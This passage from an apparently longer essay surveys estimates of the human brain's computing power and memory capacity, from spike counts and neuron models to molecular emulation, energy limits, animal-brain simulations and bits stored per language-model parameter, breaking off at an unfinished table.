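He also applied this kind of count to a chip whose speed is known, the V100, which has about 2e10 transistors and runs at about 1e9 clock cycles per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might assume one FLOP per transistor per cycle, which gives 2e19 FLOP/s. The chip performs about 1e14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. The example shows how inaccurate a count of parts can be when nobody knows which parts correspond to a useful operation. Neurons aren't transistors, though,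 and the error for the brain could be much smaller or could even be an underestimate.

### Counting time steps instead of spikes

The range of 1e13 to 1e17 depends on doing no work at a synapse until a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every tick of a clock. With steps of one millisecond and one FLOP per step, the cost is

1e14 to 1e15 synapses × 1,000 steps per second × 1 FLOP = 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s

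Counting spikes at one FLOP each gives 1e13 to 1e15, so the change adds three or four orders of magnitude. Allowing 100 FLOP per step would raise the total to between 1e19 and 1e20. Shorter steps would also raise it. Some neurons in an owl's hearing system respond to timing differences of less than ten microseconds, and a simulation with ten-microsecond steps would need 100 times as many as one with millisecond steps.

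If a synapse's weight stays the same between spikes, most of these updates change nothing, and a well-written program can skip them. A 2009 simulation by Ananthanarayanan and colleagues updated neurons at every step but synapses only when a spike arrived. Artificial neural networks often waste computation in the same way by multiplying by zero, and some chip designers try to avoid this. Counting spikes therefore seems more reasonable for ordinary signalling. Learning is a harder case because chemicals at a synapse can keep changing between spikes in ways that affect its next weight.

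### From integrate-and-fire to Hodgkin–Huxley

A model of the brain must also work out when each neuron fires, which takes roughly as many updates as there are spikes through synapses. The brain has at least 1,000 times as many synapses as neurons, but an average synapse receives at most about one spike a second, while the usual neuron models update each neuron 1,000 or more times a second.

The simplest models in common use, called integrate-and-fire, add up the inputs in a single voltage, produce a spike when it passes a threshold, and then reset it. They require 5 to 13 FLOP per millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, from 1952, uses equations to follow the different ion channels as they open and close. It needs about 120 FLOP for each tenth of a millisecond, according to figures that Izhikevich published in 2004 and Carlsmith did not check.

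| Model of each neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial network, updated every 10 ms | 100 | 1e13 |
| Integrate-and-fire | about 1e4 | about 1e15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | about 1e6 | about 1e17 |
| Deep network fitted to a detailed neuron | about 2e10 | about 2e21 |
| The detailed neuron itself (very rough) | 1e13 | 1e24 |

Estimates of the brain's total computation can rise by eleven orders of magnitude with the same number of neurons. Even for one neuron model, the total depends on how often the computer runs the model. Sarpeshkar assumed that the computer runs the Hodgkin–Huxley equations for one millisecond of simulated time per spike, rather than continuously, which takes about 1,200 FLOP per spike. At one spike per second, that would reduce the brain's total from 1e17 to about 1e14 FLOP/s.

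Izhikevich warned against integrate-and-fire models because they can't reproduce some basic behaviour, such as a neuron firing more slowly as a steady input continues. He reported that his own two-equation model can, and it needs only 13 FLOP per millisecond. Other simple models have also done fairly well, predicting 60 to 82 percent of the predictable spikes in pyramidal neurons, the main type of excitatory cell in the cortex, when researchers injected a varying current into the bodies of cells in a dish. But injecting current into the cell body bypasses the dendrites, where much of the complexity may be.

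Nobody knows how accurate the predictions have to be, because the function of a given neuron is unknown in most parts of the brain. It is clearer in a few simple circuits, such as the one in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters, where about 30 neurons produce rhythms that control muscles. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of this circuit and found that very different settings could produce similar rhythms. This suggests that a useful model need not match each cell exactly, although most models of the circuit don't reproduce how smoothly it moves from one rhythm to another.

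Carlsmith takes the Hodgkin–Huxley figure as his upper estimate for firing, and thinks it is probably more than necessary. His main doubt concerns dendrites.

### How much the dendrites compute

Dendrites carry signals to the cell body. Inputs that arrive close together on a branch can strengthen one another, and dendrites can also produce their own spikes. One set of recordings in living animals showed five to ten times as many spikes in the dendrites as in the cell body.

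Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy on the project and now runs Anthropic, suggested a reason why this might not cost much. Dendrites form a branching tree, so the number of places where branches combine signals can't exceed the number of inputs. Take a neuron with 1,000 inputs, and allow one FLOP for each addition and ten for each nonlinear step, in which the output is not simply proportional to the sum of the inputs:

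no dendrites: 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOP

ten branches: 10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOP

Adding ten branches increases the required computation by only 11 percent, but having as many branches as inputs would increase it by a factor of about 11.

That comparison assumes that the simpler model processes all 1,000 inputs at every step. But together those inputs deliver only about one spike per millisecond. If the baseline counts only spikes, calculating 100 to 1,000 dendritic branches every millisecond could multiply the computation by 100 to 1,000. How much computation dendrites add, relative to the simpler model, therefore depends on whether the baseline counts spikes or time steps.

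### A neuron as a deep network

Beniaguev and colleagues tried to measure a neuron's complexity by finding how large an artificial neural network had to be to imitate it. Their study appeared as a preprint in 2019 and in the journal *Neuron* in 2021. They fed random input patterns to an existing computer model of a large pyramidal cell from the fifth layer of the cortex and recorded its voltage and spikes. They then trained networks of different sizes to predict that output, millisecond by millisecond, from the same inputs.

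In the 2020 version, a good fit required a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. It explained 94.6 percent of the variation in the cell's voltage. For spikes, it scored 0.991 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Because spikes are rare, even a score this high can still allow many false alarms. If a cell fires once a second, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per millisecond would produce about ten false spikes for every real one.

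The researchers then removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell. The conductance of these receptors' channels depends on the local voltage, so one input can change the effect of another nearby. Without them, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. Most of the difficulty therefore came from one type of receptor rather than from the cell's overall level of detail.

Carlsmith used the seven-layer network's connections to calculate how much compute it requires. The network performs about 9 million multiplications per millisecond, each followed by an addition, or about 2e10 FLOP/s. For 1e11 neurons, this gives 2e21 FLOP/s, 20,000 times the top of his range.

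The scaling itself is doubtful because large pyramidal cells are not typical of the brain. More than half of the brain's neurons are tiny cerebellar granule cells with comparatively few synapses. If only 10 to 20 billion cortical neurons were as complex as the simulated cell, simulating them would take 2e20 to 4e20 FLOP/s.

The network's size measures how hard it is for one kind of program to imitate the cell, which may differ from how much computing the cell does. Carlsmith compares this to predicting a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer even though a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work. The researchers described their result as an upper bound and expected that smaller networks might do as well. In the 2019 version, switching from the detailed cell model to the network that imitated it had already made the simulation about 2,000 times faster.

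The estimate has since fallen further. In 2023, Spieler and colleagues matched the same simulated cell with fewer than 10,000 parameters, using a model whose internal variables fade slowly and so act as a memory. If each parameter takes about two operations per millisecond, this model needs roughly 2e7 FLOP/s per neuron, or 2e18 for the brain. That is a thousand times less than the first network needs, but still 20 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

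The simulated cell represents a rat neuron and may be too simple to stand in for a human one. In a December 2024 preprint, Aizenbud and colleagues used fitted networks to compare the two species and found that human pyramidal neurons are more complex, mainly because of their dendrites and NMDA receptors. Copying a human neuron exactly may therefore take more computation, but the study doesn't establish how much of the extra complexity the brain needs to do its work.

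Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a better test: teaching a real neuron a task their network could do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that one neuron can do the work of a large network. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on Carlsmith's report, was very sceptical that a single neuron could do such a task.

### Measuring communication instead

Some of these problems disappear if the unit is a message instead of an operation. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) uses traversed edges per second (TEPS), which measures how quickly a supercomputer can search a huge network by counting the links it follows each second. AI Impacts treats the brain's neurons as the points in the network, synapses as the links, and each spike through a synapse as one traversal. With 1.8e14 to 3.2e14 synapses, each carrying 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, the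 brain performs 1.8e13 to 6.4e14 TEPS.

In 2014 the fastest machine on this test, Sequoia at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reached 2.3e13 TEPS, just inside the brain's range. AI Impacts estimated that matching the brain would cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour at the prices of the time. It expected the cost to fall below $100 an hour in seven to fourteen years if TEPS became ten times cheaper every four years.

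The brain's figure is still a count of spikes through synapses, so it has the same uncertainties about synapses and firing rates. It doesn't require an estimate of how many FLOP equal one spike, but it assumes that a spike carries about as much information as one step of the search. It also excludes messages within a neuron, so it leaves out whatever the dendrites do.

Converting TEPS to FLOP/s again requires a conversion factor. AI Impacts compared eight leading supercomputers and found that they had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform about 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s. But that ratio depends on how engineers build supercomputers, and there is no strong reason to expect evolution to have produced the same one.

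Comparing communication instead gives a much lower answer. Christiano roughly estimated that the brain moves 1e11 bytes a second between nearby neurons and 1e9 over long distances. A V100 moves 1e12 bytes a second to and from its memory and 3e11 to other chips. If the chip is better at communication, one might guess that it is at least as good at computing, which would put the brain at or below the V100's 1e14 FLOP/s. Carlsmith puts little weight on this comparison, partly because the result changes when memory is included. At one byte per synapse, storing the brain's synaptic weights would take about 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together perform 3e17 to 3e18 FLOP/s.

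## Simulating the brain at finer levels, down to molecules

A count of spikes through synapses leaves out nearly all the chemistry inside a cell. Forecasters who think the chemistry might matter can add it to the model, but the model then needs far more computing. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, estimated how much more at several levels of detail. Their subject was a software copy of a particular brain, made by scanning the brain and simulating its parts. They calculated what it would take to run the copy at the speed of the original:

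FLOP/s = number of parts × FLOP per part at each step × steps per second

| What the model tracks | Parts | FLOP per part | Steps per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 1e13 | 1 | 100 | 1e15 |
| Spikes of single neurons | 1e15 | 10 | 1,000 | 1e18 |
| Voltages and currents within each neuron | 1e15 | 1,000 | 1e4 | 1e22 |
| Metabolism (concentrations of small molecules) | 1e18 | 1,000 | 1e4 | 1e25 |
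| Concentrations of proteins | 1e19 | 1,000 | 1e4 | 1e26 |
| States of protein complexes | 1e20 | 1,000 | 1e4 | 1e27 |
| Positions of the complexes in the cell | 1e21 | 1,000 | 1e6 | 1e30 |
| Single molecules | 1e25 | 1,000 | 1e15 | 1e43 |

The estimate rises by 28 orders of magnitude from the top row to the bottom. Twelve come from having more parts, three from doing more arithmetic for each part and thirteen from using shorter time steps. Molecules move so fast that a program has to recalculate their positions every millionth of a billionth of a second.

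Two rows contain errors. Carlsmith noticed that the figures for spiking neurons multiply to 1e19, not 1e18. For voltages and currents, Sandberg and Bostrom allowed 1,000 FLOP per millisecond for each compartment (a small piece of a neuron that the model treats as uniform), which gives 1e21, not 1e22. Their appendix gives 1.2e18 for a similar model, apparently because they treated Izhikevich's 1,200 FLOP per millisecond as 1,200 FLOP per second. Correcting this also gives about 1e21.

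### Which level is enough

In 2007 Sandberg and Bostrom's institute held a workshop in Oxford for specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing. In an informal poll, most attendees thought an emulation would need to model the brain at a level somewhere between spiking neurons and metabolism, which corresponds to 1e18 to 1e25 FLOP/s. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two others thought early emulations might have to include protein complexes. The poll is weak evidence, since people who attend a workshop on brain emulation are not a typical sample of neuroscientists.

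The participants were also considering a harder task than AI forecasters usually consider. John Fiala, a neuroscientist at the workshop, argued that a model needs at least spiking neurons to capture what is specific to one person's brain, but a machine that only has to do human work doesn't need to preserve anyone's memories. Sandberg and Bostrom also wanted to know when the earliest emulation might run. They expected early versions to need more detail than later ones because engineers would not yet know what they could leave out.

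The range from the poll covers seven orders of magnitude. Sandberg and Bostrom extrapolated two hardware trends to find when a million dollars would buy enough computing power to simulate a brain at each level. On the faster trend, they got 2019 for spiking neurons and 2044 for metabolism. On the slower trend, they got 2042 and 2087. The choice of level therefore moves the date by 25 to 45 years. The faster trend has proved too optimistic. A million dollars buys about 500 RTX 5090 graphics cards at their launch price, with a combined 5e16 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. That is a twentieth of the 1e18 that the trend implied for 2019.

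A coarse model of the brain can work only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that behaviour at a larger scale follows its own rules and hardly depends on the details below. Computers have scale separation, so a programmer can predict what a program will do from its logical operations without tracking electric currents. Turbulent fluids lack it because small eddies keep changing the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that if the brain had no scale separation at any level, nobody could emulate it.

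Some evidence suggests that small details can matter. For example, stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it has sensed. But brains work despite being noisy. A model whose errors are smaller than the noise would behave as the original brain might have, even if the two soon diverged. This is a good reason to doubt that a useful model has to follow each molecule, since the random motion of molecules is one source of the noise.

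### Proteins and microtubules

Some researchers have treated molecules as the brain's basic computing units. Thagard (2002), in *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation*, argued that models of purely electrical neurons leave out something important. A typical cell contains about a billion protein molecules. Many of these can act as switches that turn on or off when a reaction attaches a group of atoms containing phosphorus. Enzymes can amplify a signal because each one activates hundreds of molecules at the next stage. Theorists have shown that chemical reactions can in principle perform any computation that a digital computer can.

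Thagard then counted each protein as a processor. Carlsmith quotes him as multiplying a billion proteins per neuron by 100 billion neurons to get 1e17 processors, but the correct product is 1e20. For the resulting speed, Carlsmith reports 1e21 calculations per second, while Sandberg and Bostrom list 1e23 FLOP/s. Correcting the multiplication would raise these to 1e24 and 1e26.

The larger problem is that the method doesn't distinguish brains from other organs. The liver would get a similar score, because it has a comparable number of cells, also full of proteins that switch one another on and off. Thagard compared models to maps, which need different amounts of detail for different purposes. His examples show that chemistry affects how the brain works, but not that every protein performs a separate useful calculation.

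Tuszynski (2006), a physicist, made a similar estimate from microtubules, the protein tubes that form part of a cell's internal skeleton. He put the capacity of one microtubule at about 100 kilobytes and that of a neuron at a gigabyte. Ten billion neurons would then hold 1e19 bytes. If their states change about every nanosecond, the total is

1e19 bytes × 1e9 changes per second = 1e28 operations per second

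Carlsmith's survey gives Tuszynski's estimate as 1e21, seven orders of magnitude lower than Tuszynski's own figure. Both figures come from counting every possible change of state as a useful operation. A similar count based on transistors overestimated the V100's speed by a factor of 200,000.

Henry Markram, who founded the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland to simulate brain tissue, said in a 2018 talk that a real-time molecular simulation of the human brain would take about 4e29 FLOP/s. In 2012, a journalist had reported that he estimated 1e18 for a very detailed simulation. The molecular figure is close to Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for simulating the positions of protein complexes, but more than thirteen orders of magnitude below their estimate for simulating single molecules. The computation a "molecular" simulation needs therefore depends mostly on which molecular details it includes.

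### Why a simulation can cost more than the thing it simulates

These estimates have no natural upper limit, because a modeller can always divide matter into smaller parts and time into shorter steps. The computation required grows even faster at the quantum level, for which Sandberg and Bostrom gave no figure. An ordinary computer generally needs 2^300 numbers, or about 2 × 10^90, for an exact description of 300 interacting particles with two states each.

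Consider a pocket calculator that weighs 100 grams. It contains very roughly 1e25 atoms, about as many as the molecules in Sandberg and Bostrom's last row. With the same allowances for arithmetic and time steps, an atom-by-atom simulation would take

1e25 atoms × 1,000 FLOP × 1e15 steps per second = 1e43 FLOP/s

If the calculator does ten sums a second, simulating it takes 1e42 times as much arithmetic as it performs. The method gives the same estimate for the calculator as for the human brain, even if the calculator's battery is dead, because at this level the estimate depends on how much matter there is and hardly at all on what the matter does.

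Programmers have run a milder version of this experiment on the 6502, a microprocessor found in many early home computers. The chip ran at about a million cycles per second. Michael Steil and collaborators simulated its individual transistors on a modern machine running at about a billion cycles per second. The simulation completed only about 1,000 of the chip's cycles each second, so the modern machine used about a million of its own cycles for each one. An emulator that reproduces only the chip's instructions can skip most of that work.

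Writing such an emulator requires knowing the instructions, and neuroscientists don't have an equivalent list for the brain. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether the standard methods of neuroscience could discover how a chip works. They used a simulated 6502, in which they could observe and change anything. They found interesting patterns, but the methods did not reveal how the chip organises its processing. Real brains are much harder to observe, so finding the right level could take a long time even if a simple level exists.

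A detailed simulation that behaved correctly would still give an upper estimate of the computing needed, though perhaps one far above the minimum.

### The energy limit

Physics offers a different kind of bound, based on the energy that the brain uses. Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, sets a minimum energy cost for erasing information. Suppose that a memory cell could hold either 0 or 1, and a machine resets it to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible states have become one, so the cell's entropy, a measure of how many states it could be in, has fallen. The second law of thermodynamics requires entropy to rise by at least as much elsewhere, which means releasing heat. The minimum is

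energy per bit = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38e-23 joules per kelvin, T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. The brain's temperature is about 310 kelvin, so

1.38e-23 × 310 × 0.69 ≈ 3e-21 joules per bit

A power of 20 watts is 20 joules per second, which allows at most

20 ÷ 3e-21 ≈ 7e21 erasures per second

Sandberg's 2016 limit was higher, at 1.6e22, because he used 1.3e-21 joules per bit, less than half the value above. Using a power of 12 watts instead of 20 would lower the limit to 4e21. Cells also use perhaps 40 percent of the brain's energy on work other than signalling, such as making proteins and fats. None of these adjustments changes the result by as much as a factor of ten.

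An ordinary FLOP erases bits because it turns two numbers into one. With 8-bit numbers, each operation erases at least eight bits, so a computer running on the brain's power at body temperature could do at most about 9e20 FLOP/s. Existing digital multiplier designs also erase intermediate results, about 512 bits for each 8-bit multiplication, which would reduce the maximum to about 1e19 FLOP/s.

The limit rules out some claims about the brain. If Tuszynski's 1e28 operations per second each erased one bit, the brain would need at least 30 million watts. The limit doesn't rule out a simulation that takes 1e28 FLOP/s, because the simulating computer has its own power supply. It also doesn't directly cap the FLOP/s needed to match the brain, because the brain may not work by ordinary, bit-erasing operations.

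If a computation's input can be recovered from its output, a machine could in principle do it without erasing any bits, however many FLOP an ordinary computer needs. Finding the two prime factors of RSA-240 is an example, since multiplying them gives the number back. Engineers who work on reversible computing hope to use this to build machines that need far less energy per operation than Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit. If the brain did something similar, matching it could take more than 7e21 FLOP/s.

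Most of the physicists and computer scientists who discussed the question with Carlsmith thought the brain was unlikely to rely on reversible computation. Reversible hardware has to waste almost no energy, whereas a typical spike in the cortex releases tens of billions of times Landauer's minimum or more. The brain is also warm and noisy, and many of its signals spread by diffusion, which is irreversible. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, thought that some nearly reversible processes might play a part in the brain's computation, but he saw no sign in biology of what engineers in his field are trying to do. Christiano, however, pointed out that if a useful reversible mechanism had evolved early on, brains might have relied on it from the start.

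Christiano's own argument for a lower maximum is based on ATP. The brain uses at most about 2e20 ATP molecules per second. Christiano was very confident that the brain would need at least ten of them to do as much useful computing as one FLOP, which would put the requirement below 2e19 FLOP/s. Carlsmith found arguments about the brain's wasteful hardware more persuasive than Landauer's principle. He concluded that a requirement above 7e21 FLOP/s was very unlikely, but not physically impossible.

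### Worm, fly and mouse

Simulations of whole nervous systems could show directly how much detail is enough. The smallest well-studied case is the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, and in 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate. Yet by 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one in a wide range of situations. Stephen Larson, who works on the OpenWorm simulation, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does.

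A shortage of computing power can't explain why the simulated worm fails to behave properly. The Hodgkin–Huxley model takes about 1e6 FLOP/s per neuron, so the worm's 302 neurons need only about 3e8 FLOP/s, and a single V100 chip could run hundreds of thousands of such worms. Missing measurements are a more likely cause. A wiring diagram shows which cells connect, but not how strongly each connection acts or how each cell responds. The neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann told Carlsmith that a neuron can have a few dozen of the 200 to 300 known types of ion channel, and that the tools for measuring such properties have improved very little in 20 years. The failure therefore doesn't show that the models need to include molecules, since they may already have the right level of detail but the wrong settings.

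A simple model has done better with a much larger brain, the fruit fly's. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used the fly's wiring diagram to simulate more than 125,000 integrate-and-fire neurons, all with the same electrical properties, and about 50 million synapses. When they activated the simulated cells that detect sugar, the model correctly predicted neurons that help the fly start feeding. It also reproduced part of the circuit that controls grooming. At 5 to 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, the model needs only about 1e9 FLOP/s to run in real time. These results are good evidence that wiring and simple neurons can explain some behaviour, although the model doesn't learn and the tests covered only a small part of what a fly does.

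The largest simulation of a mouse's cortex uses much more detail. In November 2025, researchers from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions presented a model with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, which tracks voltages and currents within each cell. They ran it on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer rated at about 4e17 FLOP/s, and it was slower than a living cortex. That roughly fits Sandberg and Bostrom's figures. They estimate that a mouse has 0.1 percent as many synapses as a human, which implies that simulating a whole mouse brain at this level would take 1e18 to 1e19 FLOP/s. The simulation shows that existing machines can handle this much detail, but not that the detail is necessary or that the model can do what a mouse's cortex does.

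*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide are working directly towards brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 even with overlapping fields included. Slow progress may therefore reflect how few people work on the problem as well as how difficult it is.

Sandberg and Bostrom proposed finding the right level by experiment. Researchers would build the most detailed model they could, then remove detail step by step until its behaviour noticeably changed. Larson has suggested much the same for simple nervous systems. The method needs a detailed model that behaves correctly, which researchers still did not have for the worm in 2020.

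## Synapses, parameters and remembered facts as measures of memory

The brain's memory is an amount of stored information, so an estimate in FLOP/s, which is a rate, doesn't measure it. Researchers have estimated it by adding up everything the nervous system takes in, by counting the places where it could store information, and by testing what people remember. Their estimates range from about 1e9 bits to nearly 3e20, a spread of more than eleven orders of magnitude.

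### A brain that forgets nothing

The highest figure comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, whose last book appeared in 1958. He supposed that a nerve cell takes in about 14 separate impressions a second, worth one bit each, that the brain has 1e10 such cells, and that a life lasts 60 years, or about 2e9 seconds:

14 bits per second × 1e10 cells × 2e9 seconds = 2.8e20 bits

Von Neumann treated all the information that passes through the nervous system over a lifetime as the amount it stores. This assumes that the nervous system never truly erases an impression, which he thought some evidence supported. The method also counts the same information again each time one cell passes it to another. Newer measurements don't solve these problems. With 86 billion neurons firing 0.1 to 1 times a second, and one bit per spike, the lifetime total would still be 2e19 to 2e20 bits.

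If synapses hold the brain's memories, von Neumann's figure implies that each one stores between 280,000 and 2.8 million bits. In *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, Merkle (1988) considered von Neumann's figure almost certainly too high.

### Bits per synapse

A structural estimate multiplies the number of synapses by the bits each can hold. Moravec took 1e14 synapses and allowed one byte for each, which gives 1e14 bytes, or 8e14 bits. He had put the brain's speed at 1e14 instructions per second, so he thought this fitted a pattern in computers, which tend to have about a megabyte of memory for every million instructions per second. The match is weak evidence because he assumed the one-byte figure, introducing it with the words "lets say", and because with his 1988 speed estimate of 1e13 the brain would have had ten times too much memory to fit the pattern.

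Synapses vary widely in size, and larger ones are stronger, but some of the variation could be noise. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) measured how much in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*. They looked in the hippocampus of adult rats, an area involved in forming new memories, for places where one axon makes two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses have received the same spikes and belong to the same receiving cell. If experience sets their strength, they should end up the same size, so any difference between them is a measure of the noise.

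The team reconstructed the tissue in three dimensions from electron microscope images and measured the head of each dendritic spine. In 17 such pairs, the two volumes nearly matched, with a typical standard deviation of only 8.3 percent of the mean. Across all the spines, volumes varied by a factor of 60. The researchers then calculated how many distinct sizes would fit into that range if an ideal observer had to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69 percent of the time. Each size has to be about 17 percent larger than the one below:

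number of sizes = log(60) ÷ log(1.17) ≈ 26

bits per synapse = log2(26) ≈ 4.7

Requiring 76 percent accuracy instead would give 23 sizes and 4.5 bits, so the threshold matters little. The small number of pairs, all from one part of a rat's brain, is a bigger weakness. A synapse that releases its chemicals on one spike in five would also have to average over about 580 spikes to set its size this precisely, which takes nearly ten minutes at one spike a second.

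Later measurements gave similar or lower figures. In 2018 Cailey Bromer and colleagues applied the method to another part of the rat hippocampus and found 6.5 distinguishable sizes, or 2.7 bits. After stimulation that strengthened the synapses, this rose to 12.9 sizes, or 3.7 bits. In 2024 Mohammad Samavat and colleagues returned to the area that Bartol's team had studied and got 4.1 to 4.6 bits, using a measure that accounts for some sizes being more common than others.

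Theoretical models can give much less than one bit per synapse. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* analyses synapses with only two possible strengths, so each can hold at most one bit. When a neuron has many of these synapses, the information it stores grows only with the square root of their number. A neuron with four times as many synapses therefore stores only twice as much information, or half as much per synapse.

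Other methods give far more than five bits per synapse because they also count the information a brain can store by growing a synapse in one place rather than another. *The brain and the web*, an essay on Alan Dix's website, allows 34 bits to record which of 10 billion neurons a synapse reaches and 6 bits for its strength. At 40 bits per synapse, 1e14 synapses hold 4e15 bits, or 500 terabytes. This is probably too high an estimate of memory, since an axon can reach only a small part of the brain and much of the wiring comes from development rather than experience. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* makes the more general objection that counting the possible states of a synapse gives only an upper bound, and that a network may be able to store and reliably retrieve much less.

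### What people retain

Thomas Landauer, who worked at Bell Communications Research, measured memory by what people retained rather than by counting brain parts. In 1986 he published an analysis of experiments, by himself and others, in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. According to Merkle, the experimenters tested people's memory minutes to days later, often with multiple-choice questions that could detect even a vague memory. Comparing their scores with those of people who had never seen the material corrected for lucky guesses. Landauer then converted the corrected results into bits and divided by the time spent studying.

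People stored information in memory at close to two bits per second for every kind of material. Seventy years of 16-hour days contain about 1.5e9 seconds, so a lifetime at that rate comes to roughly 3e9 bits, or a few hundred megabytes. Landauer's own estimate was about 1e9 bits, which is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten.

One of Landauer's conversions treats each remembered picture as a random code. A 14-bit code can distinguish about 16,000 pictures, so the better people are at telling old pictures from new ones, the longer the code must be. He estimated 10 to 14 bits per picture. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, note that later experiments gave similar results, with 13.8 bits for adults and 10.4 for young children.

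Mollica and Piantadosi also estimated how much information an English-speaking adult has learned about the language. Their best guess is 12.5 million bits, within a range of 0.8 to 41 million. Word meanings account for 12 million of these, calculated from 40,000 words and idioms, each placed in a space of 300 dimensions at one bit per dimension. Grammar accounts for only about 700 bits. The total is about 1 percent of Landauer's estimate of what a person remembers.

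Landauer's method misses anything the tests don't cover, such as learning to ride a bicycle, an example Merkle gives. When a critic challenged the estimate, Landauer (1988) drew the distinction stated in the title of his reply, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*.

| Basis of the estimate | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of English (Mollica and Piantadosi) | sum over sounds, words and grammar | 1.25e7 |
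| Everything remembered (Landauer) | about 2 bits per second over a life | 1e9 |
| Synapse strengths (Bartol and colleagues' figure) | 1e14 to 1e15 synapses × 4.7 bits | 4.7e14 to 4.7e15 |
| Synapse strengths (Moravec) | 1e14 synapses × 8 bits | 8e14 |
| Strengths and wiring (*the brain and the web*) | 1e14 synapses × 40 bits | 4e15 |
| All impressions, with no forgetting (von Neumann) | 14 bits per second × 1e10 cells × 2e9 seconds | 2.8e20 |

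Landauer's figure fits in 125 megabytes, less than most phone apps need. Storing the synapse strengths at 4.7 bits each takes 59 to 590 terabytes, which again means thousands of chips. Depending on the measure, a forecaster could therefore conclude that computers had enough memory decades ago or that only a data centre has enough.

Landauer's estimate of 1e9 bits is one remembered bit for every 100,000 to 1,000,000 synapses. The gap is probably due partly to redundancy, since noisy components need backups. Many synapses also serve sight and movement, which his tests hardly measured. Time also limits how much a person can remember, since storing 4.7e14 bits at two bits per second would take more than seven million years.

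### One synapse, one parameter

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has made the best-known comparison between synapses and parameters. He told CBS News in 2023 that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion, yet the chatbot "knows far more than you do". He concluded that it has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". He also estimated that GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person (Fortune, 2023). On a panel in October 2023, he suggested that digital networks are "probably just a better form of intelligence", one that could not have evolved because it uses so much energy (CBMM, 2023).

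The argument assumes that a parameter and a synapse store the same amount, but at least one difference between them affects the count. A program can reuse a parameter in many places, as image networks do when they apply one small filter to every part of a picture, whereas a brain needs separate synapses for each place. A hundred trillion synapses may therefore hold fewer than a hundred trillion independent values.

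Hinton's conclusion also depends on what counts as knowledge. A chatbot's parameters mostly serve to predict text, while a person's synapses also have to control a body. Even for facts alone, a language model could know more per connection because it trained on far more text than anyone could read, rather than because it has a better learning method. A person who takes in two bits a second will know few facts per synapse however good the brain's learning rule is. Hinton also offered separate evidence about learning. He said that a large language model given a new task and only a few examples does not do much worse than an MIT undergraduate. But this comparison leaves out what the trained model and the educated adult each needed to reach that level of ability.

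### Bits per parameter

Researchers can measure what a language model stores far more directly than what a brain stores, because they can control all of the model's training data. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, which together take just under 50 bits to specify. Allen-Zhu and Li varied the number of people and the size of the model, and found that models could store about 2 bits per parameter in a form usable for answering questions.

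Reaching that level required showing the model each fact about 1,000 times. After 100 exposures, the figure was 1 bit. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, the amount of useful knowledge stored after 100 exposures fell by a further factor of 20. Starting each useful passage with a special marker reduced that loss to a factor of 2.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, removed meaning altogether. They trained small models on sequences of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities. A random token carries log2(2,048) = 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. No pattern exists for the model to learn, so if it makes a sequence cheaper to encode, it must have memorised part of it:

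bits memorised = 704 − bits needed to encode the sequence with the model's help

The total information memorized across all the sequences rose with the amount of data, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits did not store memorized information.

The result depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok? (2026)* reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter in a similar test with random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize? (2026)* measured small sets of parameters added to already trained models and got 2.0 bits per parameter in one case, which may be an underestimate because training was short. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes (2026)* uses a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter and the facts a model can reproduce to estimate the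 size of models whose parameter counts are secret.

For a model with a trillion parameters, these measurements imply:

| What the model stores | Bits per parameter | Total bits | Multiple of Landauer's 1e9 |
|---|---|---|---|
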